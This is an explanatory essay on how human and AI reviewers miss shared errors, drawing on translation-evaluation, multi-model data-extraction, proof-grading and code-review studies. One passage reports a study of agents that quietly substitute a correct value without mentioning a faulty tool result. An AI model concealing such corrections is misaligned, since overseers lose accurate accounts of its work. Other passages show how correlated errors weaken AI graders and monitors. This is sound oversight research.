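Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, did give translators the same starting marks. The marks came from GEMBA, which is based on GPT-4 and was also one of the two automatic systems in the Google experiment. The translators used Error Span Annotation, which is simpler than MQM. They marked errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

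Translators' lists contained an average of 1.63 errors per segment with GEMBA's help and 0.45 without it. The correlation between scores calculated from two translators' marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the shared starting marks. The correlation between scores the translators gave directly also rose, from 0.38 to 0.53, but the translators had seen the same marks before scoring.

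Planted errors provide better evidence that the translators were still paying attention. The researchers damaged some of the translations, for example by ending a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never", and made sure GEMBA's marks did not cover the damage. Translators with AI help marked 71% of the planted errors, and those without it marked 56%. The translators with AI help may have had an advantage, because each had fewer segments to check.

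Translators working alone left 44% of these planted, often glaring errors unmarked. But they scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, so some must have noticed that something was wrong without marking where. With AI help, translators marked more of the errors but scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases.

Whether translators accepted GEMBA's marks depended partly on how much they trusted it, not only on the marks themselves. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error that it had missed, and 73% in the document just after. Similarly, the contractors sometimes believed in bugs that a model had invented.

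Translators added nothing in 88% of the segments where GEMBA had marked nothing. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that GEMBA's recall was high. But translators who trusted a blank segment, or who checked it quickly, would also have added nothing. The Google experiment suggests that automatic systems miss a great deal. When its translators worked from scratch, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did, and when they revised the automatic lists, they added many errors.

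Much of this contrast probably comes from how thorough the translators were, since a system can seem to find nearly every error when the people checking it find few themselves. In one experiment, translators working alone marked less than a third as many errors as GEMBA, while in the other they marked far more than the automatic systems.

Automatic marks may still help thorough translators. In the Google experiment, translators who started from automatic marks produced lists that matched other translators' revised lists more closely than their own original lists had. Character F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.38 from Chinese to English, and from 0.37 to 0.43 from English to German. The translators also worked slightly faster than they had the first time. But they had already marked the same translations once, so the second reading could explain some of the improvement.

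### Taking more time

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested how many errors careful translators would find in English to Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. Their 13 professional linguists worked without time pressure and used a more detailed method. Another group, with verified English skills but not necessarily translation experience, used nearly the same method as the competition.

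| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Second group, nearly the same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

If all the linguists' marks were real errors, the competition's annotators found at most 14% of the errors. If only half were real, they found at most 28%. The linguists' method encouraged them to record slight flaws, but this does not explain why the second group also marked five times as many errors as the competition's annotators.

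The missed errors affected the results. Seven of the eight sources of translations that Popov and colleagues studied were statistically indistinguishable on the scores that the competition's annotators gave directly, but the linguists' scores separated the eight into seven distinct groups.

### Human lists as the standard for AI

Incomplete human lists of errors also make automatic error detection harder to evaluate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic systems still have difficulty balancing precision and recall. But the shared task treats human marks as the correct answers. If those marks covered only a third of the real errors, a system that found every error and raised no false alarms would have a measured precision of 33%.

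*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), a study of translations from Chinese, reports that all the models tested were stricter than human annotators and often more sensitive to subtle errors. Some of the models' marks that count as false alarms may therefore be errors that people missed.

Planted errors would help measure how many errors the human lists leave out. WMT's organisers have inserted some in the past, and *REBEAL* (2026) removes the records of whether annotators caught these planted errors before it counts natural ones. For the 2025 competition, the organisers had all annotators mark a fixed set of translations, which Lavie and colleagues say is a better test of reliability than improvised attention checks. Comparing the annotators' marks can identify someone who differs from the rest, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them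 miss unless the organisers already know it is there.

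## Four language models that agree about company filings

Comparing reviewers' lists cannot show which errors they all missed, so someone has to read the material that none of them flagged. Gun (2026) did this in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* for four language models that extract data from American companies' annual reports.

When a company borrows money, the loan agreement often includes financial covenants, which are promises to stay within certain limits. For example, a company might promise that its leverage ratio, a measure of its debt, will not exceed 4 to 1. Breaking such a promise can give the lender more control over the company. Researchers who study corporate debt therefore want to know which companies disclose such a numerical limit. Gun built a system that answers yes or no for each of 15,600 annual reports, or filings, from 2000 to 2025.

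Keyword rules first selected the passages most likely to matter, typically about 12% of a document. Four models (two versions of Google's Gemma, plus Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron) then read the same passages with the same instructions and recorded each covenant they found, with a supporting quote. Software dropped a record if it could not find the quote in the passage or convert the threshold to a number, or if the model had labelled the threshold as coming from something other than a debt agreement, such as banking regulation. A model's answer for a filing was yes if at least one of its records remained. All four models gave the same answer for about 89% of filings.

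### Reading 420 filings in full

Gun grouped the filings by the four models' answers and drew a random sample from each group. Two more capable models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read the sampled filings in full, including any attached debt documents, and quoted the thresholds they found. The two models agreed on 410 of the 420 filings, and Gun settled the other ten.

| Answers of the four models | Filings | Sampled | Sampled filings with a threshold |
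|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 2,834 | 140 | 138 |
| Mixed | 1,736 | 60 | 48 |
| All no, debt document attached | 833 | 60 | 11 |
| All no, no debt document attached | 9,458 | 120 | 5 |
| All no, keyword rules selected no text | 739 | 40 | 0 |

When all four models answered yes, they were almost always right. Of the 220 sampled filings where all four answered no, 16 (7%) had a threshold. The sample overrepresents filings with an attached debt document, which make up 27% of the sample but only 8% of the filings it represents. After correcting for this, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 9.2%.

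The 5% error rate applies to the unanimous negatives, which are most of the filings, so the missed filings make up 3.7% of the total. Only about 31% of all filings state a threshold, which means all four models missed about one in eight of those. No model's recall, here the share of filings with a threshold that it flags, could therefore exceed about 88%. Allowing only for sampling error in the number of missed filings, that ceiling could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%.

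Each model's recall was lower still. Each one flagged 23% to 25% of filings, so even if every flag was correct, it found at most 73% to 80% of the filings with a threshold.

These figures come from a study by one author, in which language models did most of the reading. The 5% is too low if both readers overlooked a threshold that the four models also missed, and too high if both accepted a clause that doesn't qualify. Gun checked 40 clauses without seeing the readers' labels. Of the 30 with a settled answer, Gun agreed with the readers on 24, disagreed on two and could not decide on four. This is some evidence that the readers were right about the clauses they examined, but it doesn't show how many thresholds both overlooked.

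Readers of this kind make mistakes. In another test, Gun gave twelve other models a broader question about selected passages from 500 documents. The Anthropic reader disagreed with the twelve models' unanimous answer on 11 documents. Gun read those 11 and found that the reader was wrong on seven, all twelve models had missed a covenant in two, and two were unclear.

### Why comparing answers cannot reveal a shared error

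Gun also proves that comparing models' answers cancels out any error they share. Suppose two models, A and B, extract an amount from the same document. Each answer is the sum of three parts:

A's answer = correct amount + shared error + A's own error

B's answer = correct amount + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting B's answer from A's cancels the error they share and leaves only A's own error minus B's own error. If the correct amount is $50 million and a shared rule makes both answers $10 million too low, A's answer is $40 million when it has no error of its own. B's is $41 million if its own error adds $1 million. Without the shared error, the answers would be $50 million and $51 million, which also differ by $1 million.

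The same is true of yes-or-no answers, except that an error flips the answer instead of adding to it. In this table, B makes no errors of its own.

| Filing states a threshold | Shared error | A's own error | A's answer | B's answer | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
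| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

When both models miss a threshold in a filing, they give the same answers as they would if the filing had no threshold. Any statistic calculated only from the answers is therefore the same in both cases.

The proof is simple arithmetic and does not show how common shared errors are. To test their effect, Gun changed one rule that all four models followed. At first, only thresholds in the body of the annual report counted. When thresholds in attached debt documents also counted, the share of filings each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. In 310 filings, all four models switched from no to yes. The readers checked 100 of these and found that 98 did state a threshold. Under the narrower rule, all four models had therefore been wrong about nearly all of these filings,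 and comparing their answers would not have revealed the errors.

The rule also affected a result that a researcher might publish. Disclosure of thresholds rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the body of the report was counted, but by less than 8 when attached documents were included.

Correcting for chance agreement does not help. When the rule changed, kappa rose slightly for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1, a similar coefficient, fell for every pair. They differed because they respond differently to how often the models answer yes.

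The Dawid–Skene model, a standard statistical method for combining labels from several people, does no better. It estimates each labeller's error rates from the answers alone, usually by assuming that their mistakes are independent. Four independent labellers with high recall would hardly ever all miss the same threshold, so the method estimated that each unanimous negative had less than a 0.01% chance of being wrong. Based on the full readings, the chance was about 5%. The method also estimated each language model's recall at 87% to 93%, well above the maximum of 73% to 80% implied by the number of flags.

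Pólya's proofreading formula also underestimates the misses. Applied to Nemotron and the smaller Gemma model, it gives an estimate that both missed thresholds in about 0.5% of filings. According to the readers, all four models missed thresholds in 3.7%.

### Where the missed thresholds came from

Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules that the four models shared:

- Five thresholds were outside the passages that the keyword rules had selected.
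- Eight were of a kind that Gun wanted to count but that the instructions did not ask the models to record as financial covenants. One, for example, required the company to pay its revolving loan down to zero for 30 days every year.
- Two were formulas, such as a base amount plus a share of future income, which the software could not convert to a number.
- One was an ordinary covenant that all four models had found. The sentence ran across a page break, and the models' quotes left out the page number and header, so the software could not match the quotes to the text and dropped all four records.

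None of the 16 was a clause that the models simply overlooked even though it was in their passages and covered by their instructions. More models with the same passages and instructions would therefore probably have missed them too. Gun later ran two more models, and all six switched together in 270 of the 310 filings that had switched from no to yes.

A common way to save human effort is to accept the answers on which models agree and send only the disagreements to a reviewer. Here, the reviewer would have seen about 11% of the filings. This would have been useful, because 48 of the 60 sampled filings with mixed answers did have a threshold. But the reviewer would have seen none of the 16 shared misses.

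Another group of errors depended more on the models' own judgement. When Gun stopped dropping thresholds that the models had labelled as not coming from debt, all four models' answers changed from no to yes in 56 filings. Both readers found a debt covenant in every one. In 44 of these filings, all four models had labelled the same clause as a capital requirement set by regulators. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they listed capital, leverage and liquidity requirements as regulatory, which loan covenants can also impose. But the instructions cannot be the only cause, since about a quarter of the clauses involved a type of test that was not on the list.

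A newer version of Qwen had answered yes for 41 of the 56 filings, so adding it would have turned most of these shared misses into disagreements. The other added model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, had answered no for at least 47.

### How the definition of an error changes the miss rate

Eight of the 16 misses count as errors only because the models' instructions were narrower than Gun's definition. If only plain maintenance tests count, meaning limits that a borrower must meet at regular dates, four misses remain and the estimated error rate among unanimous negatives falls from about 5% to about 1%. Even the lower figure is uncertain. In the largest group, filings without an attached debt document, no such miss was found in 120 filings, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

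The 5% matters to a researcher who needs every threshold that fits the broader definition, but it is not a fair measure of how well the models followed their instructions.

The definition made an even larger difference in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026). In this study, AI agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. An automatic detector looked for "quiet replacements", in which the agent used the correct value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. Two annotators then judged 30 flagged and 30 unflagged events without seeing which ones the detector had flagged.

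The detector had 87% precision and 50% recall against one annotator's labels. This annotator said it had missed ten quiet replacements, but in eight of them the agent had repeated the calculation, and the detector's definition excludes such cases. Recall was 83% without those eight. The annotators' task also excluded such cases, so 83% is probably the fairer figure.

Eight events could change the result this much because the researchers sampled 30 of the 2,148 events that the detector had not flagged. Each unflagged event that this annotator could judge stood for about 90 others. By the other annotator's labels, precision was 75% and recall was 71%. The two annotators agreed about whether an event was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42 cases.

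### Correlated errors across models

Models also make the same errors when they do not share extraction rules. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On a harder set, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

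When one model grades another and both make the same mistake, the grader will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

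p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 8% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.64% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.56, they both accept 4.8%, so the second model would make 60% of the first model's errors.

A correlation that high is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

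Choosing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge claims from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap came from how often each classifier was wrong on its own, which changing families does not necessarily reduce.

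Unanimity among more models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. On one set of 1,000 pairs, the models gave unanimous answers for 319, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If the models' errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been correct. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Some of the errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the pairs were those on which people disagreed most.

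Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after allowing for their higher accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that it was not mainly due to all the models failing the hardest ones.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of the similarity is surprising. When they accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

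But the researchers also show how this correction can hide real similarity. They can only judge which questions are hard by which ones models get wrong, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will simply look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but a correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. In the larger of their two question-answering datasets, models also fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them, and question difficulty could not explain this grouping.

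For someone who relies on agreement, this dispute is about why models share errors, not how many they share. Two models that fail the same hard question are both wrong whatever the cause, just as two proofreaders who have never met can miss the same hard errors. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A different kind of model may find the error if the models share a weakness from similar training, but changing the model will not help much if the question is hard for every model or a rule has removed the relevant text.

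### Sampling what nobody flagged

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this method misses the error because their answers are consistent. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, depending on the set and the type of classifier they were compared with. Contradictions alone could establish only that at least 2% to 11% was false.

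Gun therefore recommends reading a random sample of the outputs on which all the models agree, including those that none of them flagged. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method to find test questions with wrong answer keys. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag.

Recall also depends on how many questions the method flags, so even these two percentages do not determine it. The method would find about 59% of the faulty questions if it flagged 5% of all questions, but only about 21% if it flagged 1%.

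For the covenant filings, such a sample needs to be largest among the unanimous negatives without an attached debt document. A missed threshold was over four times as likely in filings with an attachment (18% compared with 4%), but there are so many more filings without one that they probably contain over 70% of the missed thresholds. The estimate for this group depends on just five misses in 120 filings, which is compatible with anything from about 130 to 890 filings with missed thresholds among the 9,458. Reading more of these filings would therefore do the most to narrow the estimate.

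## Mathematical proofs checked by experts, models and proof checkers

Sampling the company filings gave only an estimate of how many thresholds all the models had missed. Mathematics sometimes allows a complete check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most proofs never get such a check. Experts or language models read them instead, and as in other fields, their agreement on errors is little evidence of how many they missed.

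### Agreement on the result and on the reasoning

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians write research-level problems and grade the proofs that language models produce. To test how reliable the grades are, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons between graders. The table leaves out cases where either grader was unsure or the question did not apply.

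| Question about the answer | Graders agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it cite made-up facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

The grading page shows the problem author's solution next to the model's answer, so graders can judge the end result by comparing the two. They have to find the faulty steps themselves, without a list. OpenAI's raters similarly agreed most about bugs that someone had described to them.

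Agreement of 66.7% is not far above chance. If each grader had reported faulty logic in 40% of answers at random, they would have agreed on 52%. The figure is also very weak evidence about recall. Two graders would disagree on a third of answers if two thirds of the answers had faulty logic and each grader independently noticed it half the time. They would disagree about as often if every answer were sound and each grader independently wrongly flagged 21% of them.

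Some of the disagreements were false alarms. Schmitt and colleagues found that the person grading an answer second sometimes rejected it because they did not know that a theorem it cited was real and applied to the problem. The benchmark's official grades come from the problems' authors, who are less likely to make this mistake.

Models' mistakes can also be hard to see. According to Schmitt and colleagues, a typical flawed proof contains a single wrong claim or unjustified assumption, often presented as a "well-known result", that makes the problem much easier. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so someone who compares their proofs may mistake the shared error for confirmation.

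### Dividing a proof into modules

A formal proof is easy to check because each step has one precise meaning and each part can be verified separately. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to keep these advantages while leaving the mathematics in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, such as lemmas and propositions. Each module states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The instructions forbid the model to repair mistakes, and an optional check compares the new version with the original.
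2. The model checks each module separately. It assumes that any other modules the argument relies on are correct, and looks only for errors in this one.
3. The model reviews all the objections together, discards those that are trivial or that the rewriting caused, and traces the rest to passages in the original proof.
4. The process runs several times, and a proof passes only if no run finds an error.

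In one example, a proof shows that a set of numbers cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, the two claims may be pages apart. The rewritten version gives the model the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misuses it.

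The review in the third step is essential. When Barkallah and colleagues counted every objection to a module as an error, the method did worse than asking the model to find mistakes in the original proof.

### A test against referees' reports

The hardest test used proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. In its second batch, four systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one.

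Barkallah and colleagues left out one system because its proofs contained so many errors. From the rest, they kept only the proofs on which all the referees agreed. Of the 16 that remained, every referee thought that 13 needed major revisions and that three were essentially flawless. The referees' reports on the 13 flawed proofs described 24 different errors.

The researchers compared their method with a direct check, in which the model read the original proof and listed its errors. Both used GPT-5.5.

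| Method | Precision, one run | Recall, one run | Recall, several runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | 76% | 54% | about 54% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 77% | 66% | 71% |

The two methods had almost the same precision in a single run. The difference in recall is promising but uncertain, because it amounts to about three errors (16 compared with 13).

These recall figures count only errors that the referees found. A single run of pseudo-formalization found about 16 of the 24, and its precision implies that it also raised about five objections that matched nothing in the reports. Suppose the proofs actually contained 48 errors and the referees found only half of them. The run would have found between 16 and 21 of the 48, depending on how many of the five extra objections were right. Its recall would be 33% to 44% instead of 66%, while its precision could be as high as 100%.

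Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, so they count every other objection as a false alarm. They also left out the proofs on which referees disagreed. This may have made the test easier, since referees are more likely to disagree about a proof when one of them overlooks a serious error.

### When one flag is enough to reject

Rejecting a proof if any run flags an error is a deliberately pessimistic rule. Further runs can add flags but never remove any, so recall can only rise or stay the same. If each run catches an error with probability r, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs catches it is

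1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If r were 0.66 for every error, two runs would catch 88% of the errors and four would catch 99%. In the First Proof test, extra runs raised recall only to 71%, or about one more error, and they barely raised the recall of the direct check.

As with the two proofreaders, the errors that remain after the first run are mostly hard to find. Rewriting is a second possible cause in the First Proof test. To save money, the researchers rewrote each proof only once and used that version in every run, so no run could have found a mistake that the rewriting had hidden. Rewriting cannot be the whole explanation, because the direct check didn't use it and still did not improve.

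In a hypothetical example, a set of proofs contains 100 errors. Each run has a 0.9 probability of catching each of 70 errors and a 0.06 probability of catching each of the other 30. It also raises 19 false alarms. Ten are the same every time and nine are new, so each further run adds nine false alarms to the total.

| Runs | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 19 | 77% |
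| 2 | 73% | 28 | 72% |
| 4 | 77% | 46 | 62% |
| 8 | 82% | 82 | 50% |

The second run finds eight more errors. From the fifth run on, each run finds between one and two more errors and raises nine more false alarms. Whether such a run is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm.

The rule can also reject many correct proofs. If each run independently rejected 10% of them, the rule would reject 57% after eight runs. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because a model tends to repeat the same false objection.

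Barkallah and colleagues also tested eight runs on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed 109 errors in total. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of them. The true share missed may be higher, because a flag counted as correct if it pointed to the right lemma or theorem, even if it gave the wrong reason. Precision was low, but some apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the authors had not disclosed.

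### Natural errors in competition answers

The errors in *Hard2Verify* are ones that models made on their own. Three leading models of 2025 wrote 200 answers to 80 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Each answer then went through three rounds of review.

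The reviews settled disagreements between annotators, so the final marks do not show how often experts working independently would have agreed. The average answer took 90 minutes to mark and 63 minutes to review, which makes the marks more trustworthy than those from a quick reading. But a step would still count as correct if the annotator and every reviewer missed its error.

By these marks, 158 of the 200 answers contained at least one incorrect step. The table shows how several models did when they checked all 200. A model rejected an answer if it marked any step as incorrect. Precision is calculated from the published rates.

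| Model checking the answers | Precision of its rejections | Flawed answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 9% |
| o3 | 97% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 80% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were almost equally likely to be right when they rejected an answer, but GPT-4.1 passed 126 of the 158 flawed answers, while GPT-5 passed only ten. Precision was high for every model partly because most of the answers were flawed. A model that rejected answers at random would have been right 79% of the time.

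GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed answers (its output-level recall), but when the researchers asked for the first incorrect step, it identified that step in 63% of them. The annotators had counted every step that depended on an earlier mistake as incorrect, so flawed answers contained about five incorrect steps on average. A model that missed the original mistake could still reject the answer because of a later step, so output-level recall does not measure how often the model understood what was wrong.

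Repeated checking helped here only under the pessimistic rule. With eight runs, both methods that Barkallah and colleagues compared found about 90% of the incorrect steps, and pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps than the direct check. *Hard2Verify* instead used a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a small open model. The vote was hardly better than one judgement, but letting the model reason for longer improved its results considerably.

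A majority vote is unlikely to catch an error that a model usually misses. If each run has a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of five independent runs will catch it 83% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 16% of the time. Adding runs makes the majority even less likely to catch it.

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded AI-written, university-level proofs in subjects such as algebra and probability. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%.

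The experts marked 32.3% of the proofs as failing, while the model marked only 9.8% as failing. Even if the experts had also failed every proof that the model failed, the model's output-level recall (the share of the experts' failed proofs that it caught) would be at most about 30%.

### Errors planted in olympiad solutions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in proofs, as medical editors had done in manuscripts. They altered correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to match particular grades on the official scale from 0 to 7. The resulting set, Trojan-Bench, contains 48 solutions. The most common planted errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems.

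Two experts graded the solutions independently, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Their grades were the same in 58% of cases and within one point in 85%. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on one grade for each solution.

Most models gave higher grades than the experts. Gemini 3 Pro, which also had the marking scheme and a correct solution, awarded about 1.4 points too many on average, and 2.6 too many for solutions that the experts had given zero. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead gave grades 0.6 points too low on average. These averages do not show how many flawed solutions a model would pass, because that depends on the pass mark.

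The models could be consistent without being right. When Gemini 3 Pro graded each solution 16 times, it gave the same grade every time, or nearly every time, for 38 of the 48, and using the most common grade did not make it more accurate. It gave 7 points all 16 times to one solution that the experts had given 5. In at least one of those attempts, it identified the algebraic error but dismissed it as a copying slip, so it disagreed with the experts about how serious the error was.

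Another model, Kimi-K2.5, gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a solution that the experts had scored zero. Without the marking scheme, it gave the solution an average of 0.7 points and listed six major problems. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker models use the scheme as a checklist and award points when a solution mentions the right theorem, even if the solution applies it incorrectly.

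Agreement between different models was no better a guide. The stronger models' grades matched each other more closely than they matched the experts', as one would expect if the models tended to overlook or excuse the same errors.

Asking the model a different question helped more than repeating the same one. Ospanov and colleagues had the model write the best case for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly judge which case the solution best supported. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average overestimate from 1.4 points to 0.3. Arguing for a zero requires looking for faults in the solution, so the model may find errors it would otherwise overlook.

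### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Anyone who uses a well-known result must prove it in the same language or declare it as an assumption. The checker examines every step, so its recall for invalid steps is 100% unless the checker has a bug.

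Checking proofs by computer can find errors that generations of experts have missed. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, and the human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

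Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but it still had a gap concerning one family, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a conventional proof in 2004. Experts had therefore been right about the theorem before they had a complete proof of it.

A proof checker would have rejected a formal proof with the same gap, unless the proof's writers had declared the missing part as an assumption. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to complete a formal proof of the odd order theorem, an early part of the classification.

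A successful formalization does not necessarily reveal every error in the original text, because the checker examines only the formal proof. If the writers replace a faulty argument with a different one that works, the formal proof will pass and the original error may go unnoticed. A failed attempt does not always indicate an error either, since a step that the writers cannot formalize may be correct but leave out details that they have not managed to supply.

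A checker also cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Suppose someone formalizing the classification of finite simple groups accidentally defined a group to include only commutative groups, in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. The finite simple groups of this kind are those with a prime number of elements, which students can prove in a few lines. The checker would correctly accept that proof, even though it leaves out nearly all of the difficult cases. A contradictory definition would be worse, because nothing would satisfy it and any claim about the objects it describes would be provable.

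People therefore still have to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on and any assumptions declared in the proof. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so experts can examine them more carefully than they could 15,000 pages. But recall for errors in this part again depends on the readers. If they all overlook the same mistaken definition, the checker will accept every valid proof that uses it.

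## An AI code reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms

Most software never gets a formal proof, so its developers depend on reviewers to find bugs. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described an AI reviewer that OpenAI had built into Codex, its coding agent. It checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run the code.

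Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall for OpenAI's code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a reviewer that wastes their time.

### The case for precision

A reviewer prevents bugs only if someone reads its comments. Suppose one reviewer flags 70% of the bugs in a project but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half of its comments. They will see 35% of the bugs. If another reviewer flags 50% and developers read 90% of its comments, they will see 45%, so the reviewer with lower recall would prevent more bugs.

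Companies learned this from older programs that search code for bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes how one company, Coverity, built a business on such a program. According to the reader pm215's summary in *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Coverity considered more than 30% false alarms definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. It chose to raise fewer false alarms even when that meant finding fewer bugs. Google's guide to software engineering, published on Abseil, adds that developers react just as badly to a correct warning if they mistake it for a false alarm.

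AI reviewers can lose users' trust in the same way. CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that users found the reviews too pedantic after CodeRabbit moved its reviewer to GPT-5. Even correct comments can take a long time to check. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described thinking a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. A developer who has just dismissed several false alarms is unlikely to spend an hour on the next comment.

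The loss of recall can be small. Yang and colleagues compared a standard review prompt, which asked for important findings only, with one that asked for a comprehensive review. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's top five comments included 49% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and with the comprehensive prompt they included 54%. The comprehensive prompt also raised the model's comments per change from 3.6 to 5.4, and the researchers did not measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms. Claude Opus 5 found slightly fewer of the missed bugs with the comprehensive prompt.

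### The value of a comment

Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each comment to outweigh its expected cost. They express this as

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking a comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage a wrong comment causes.

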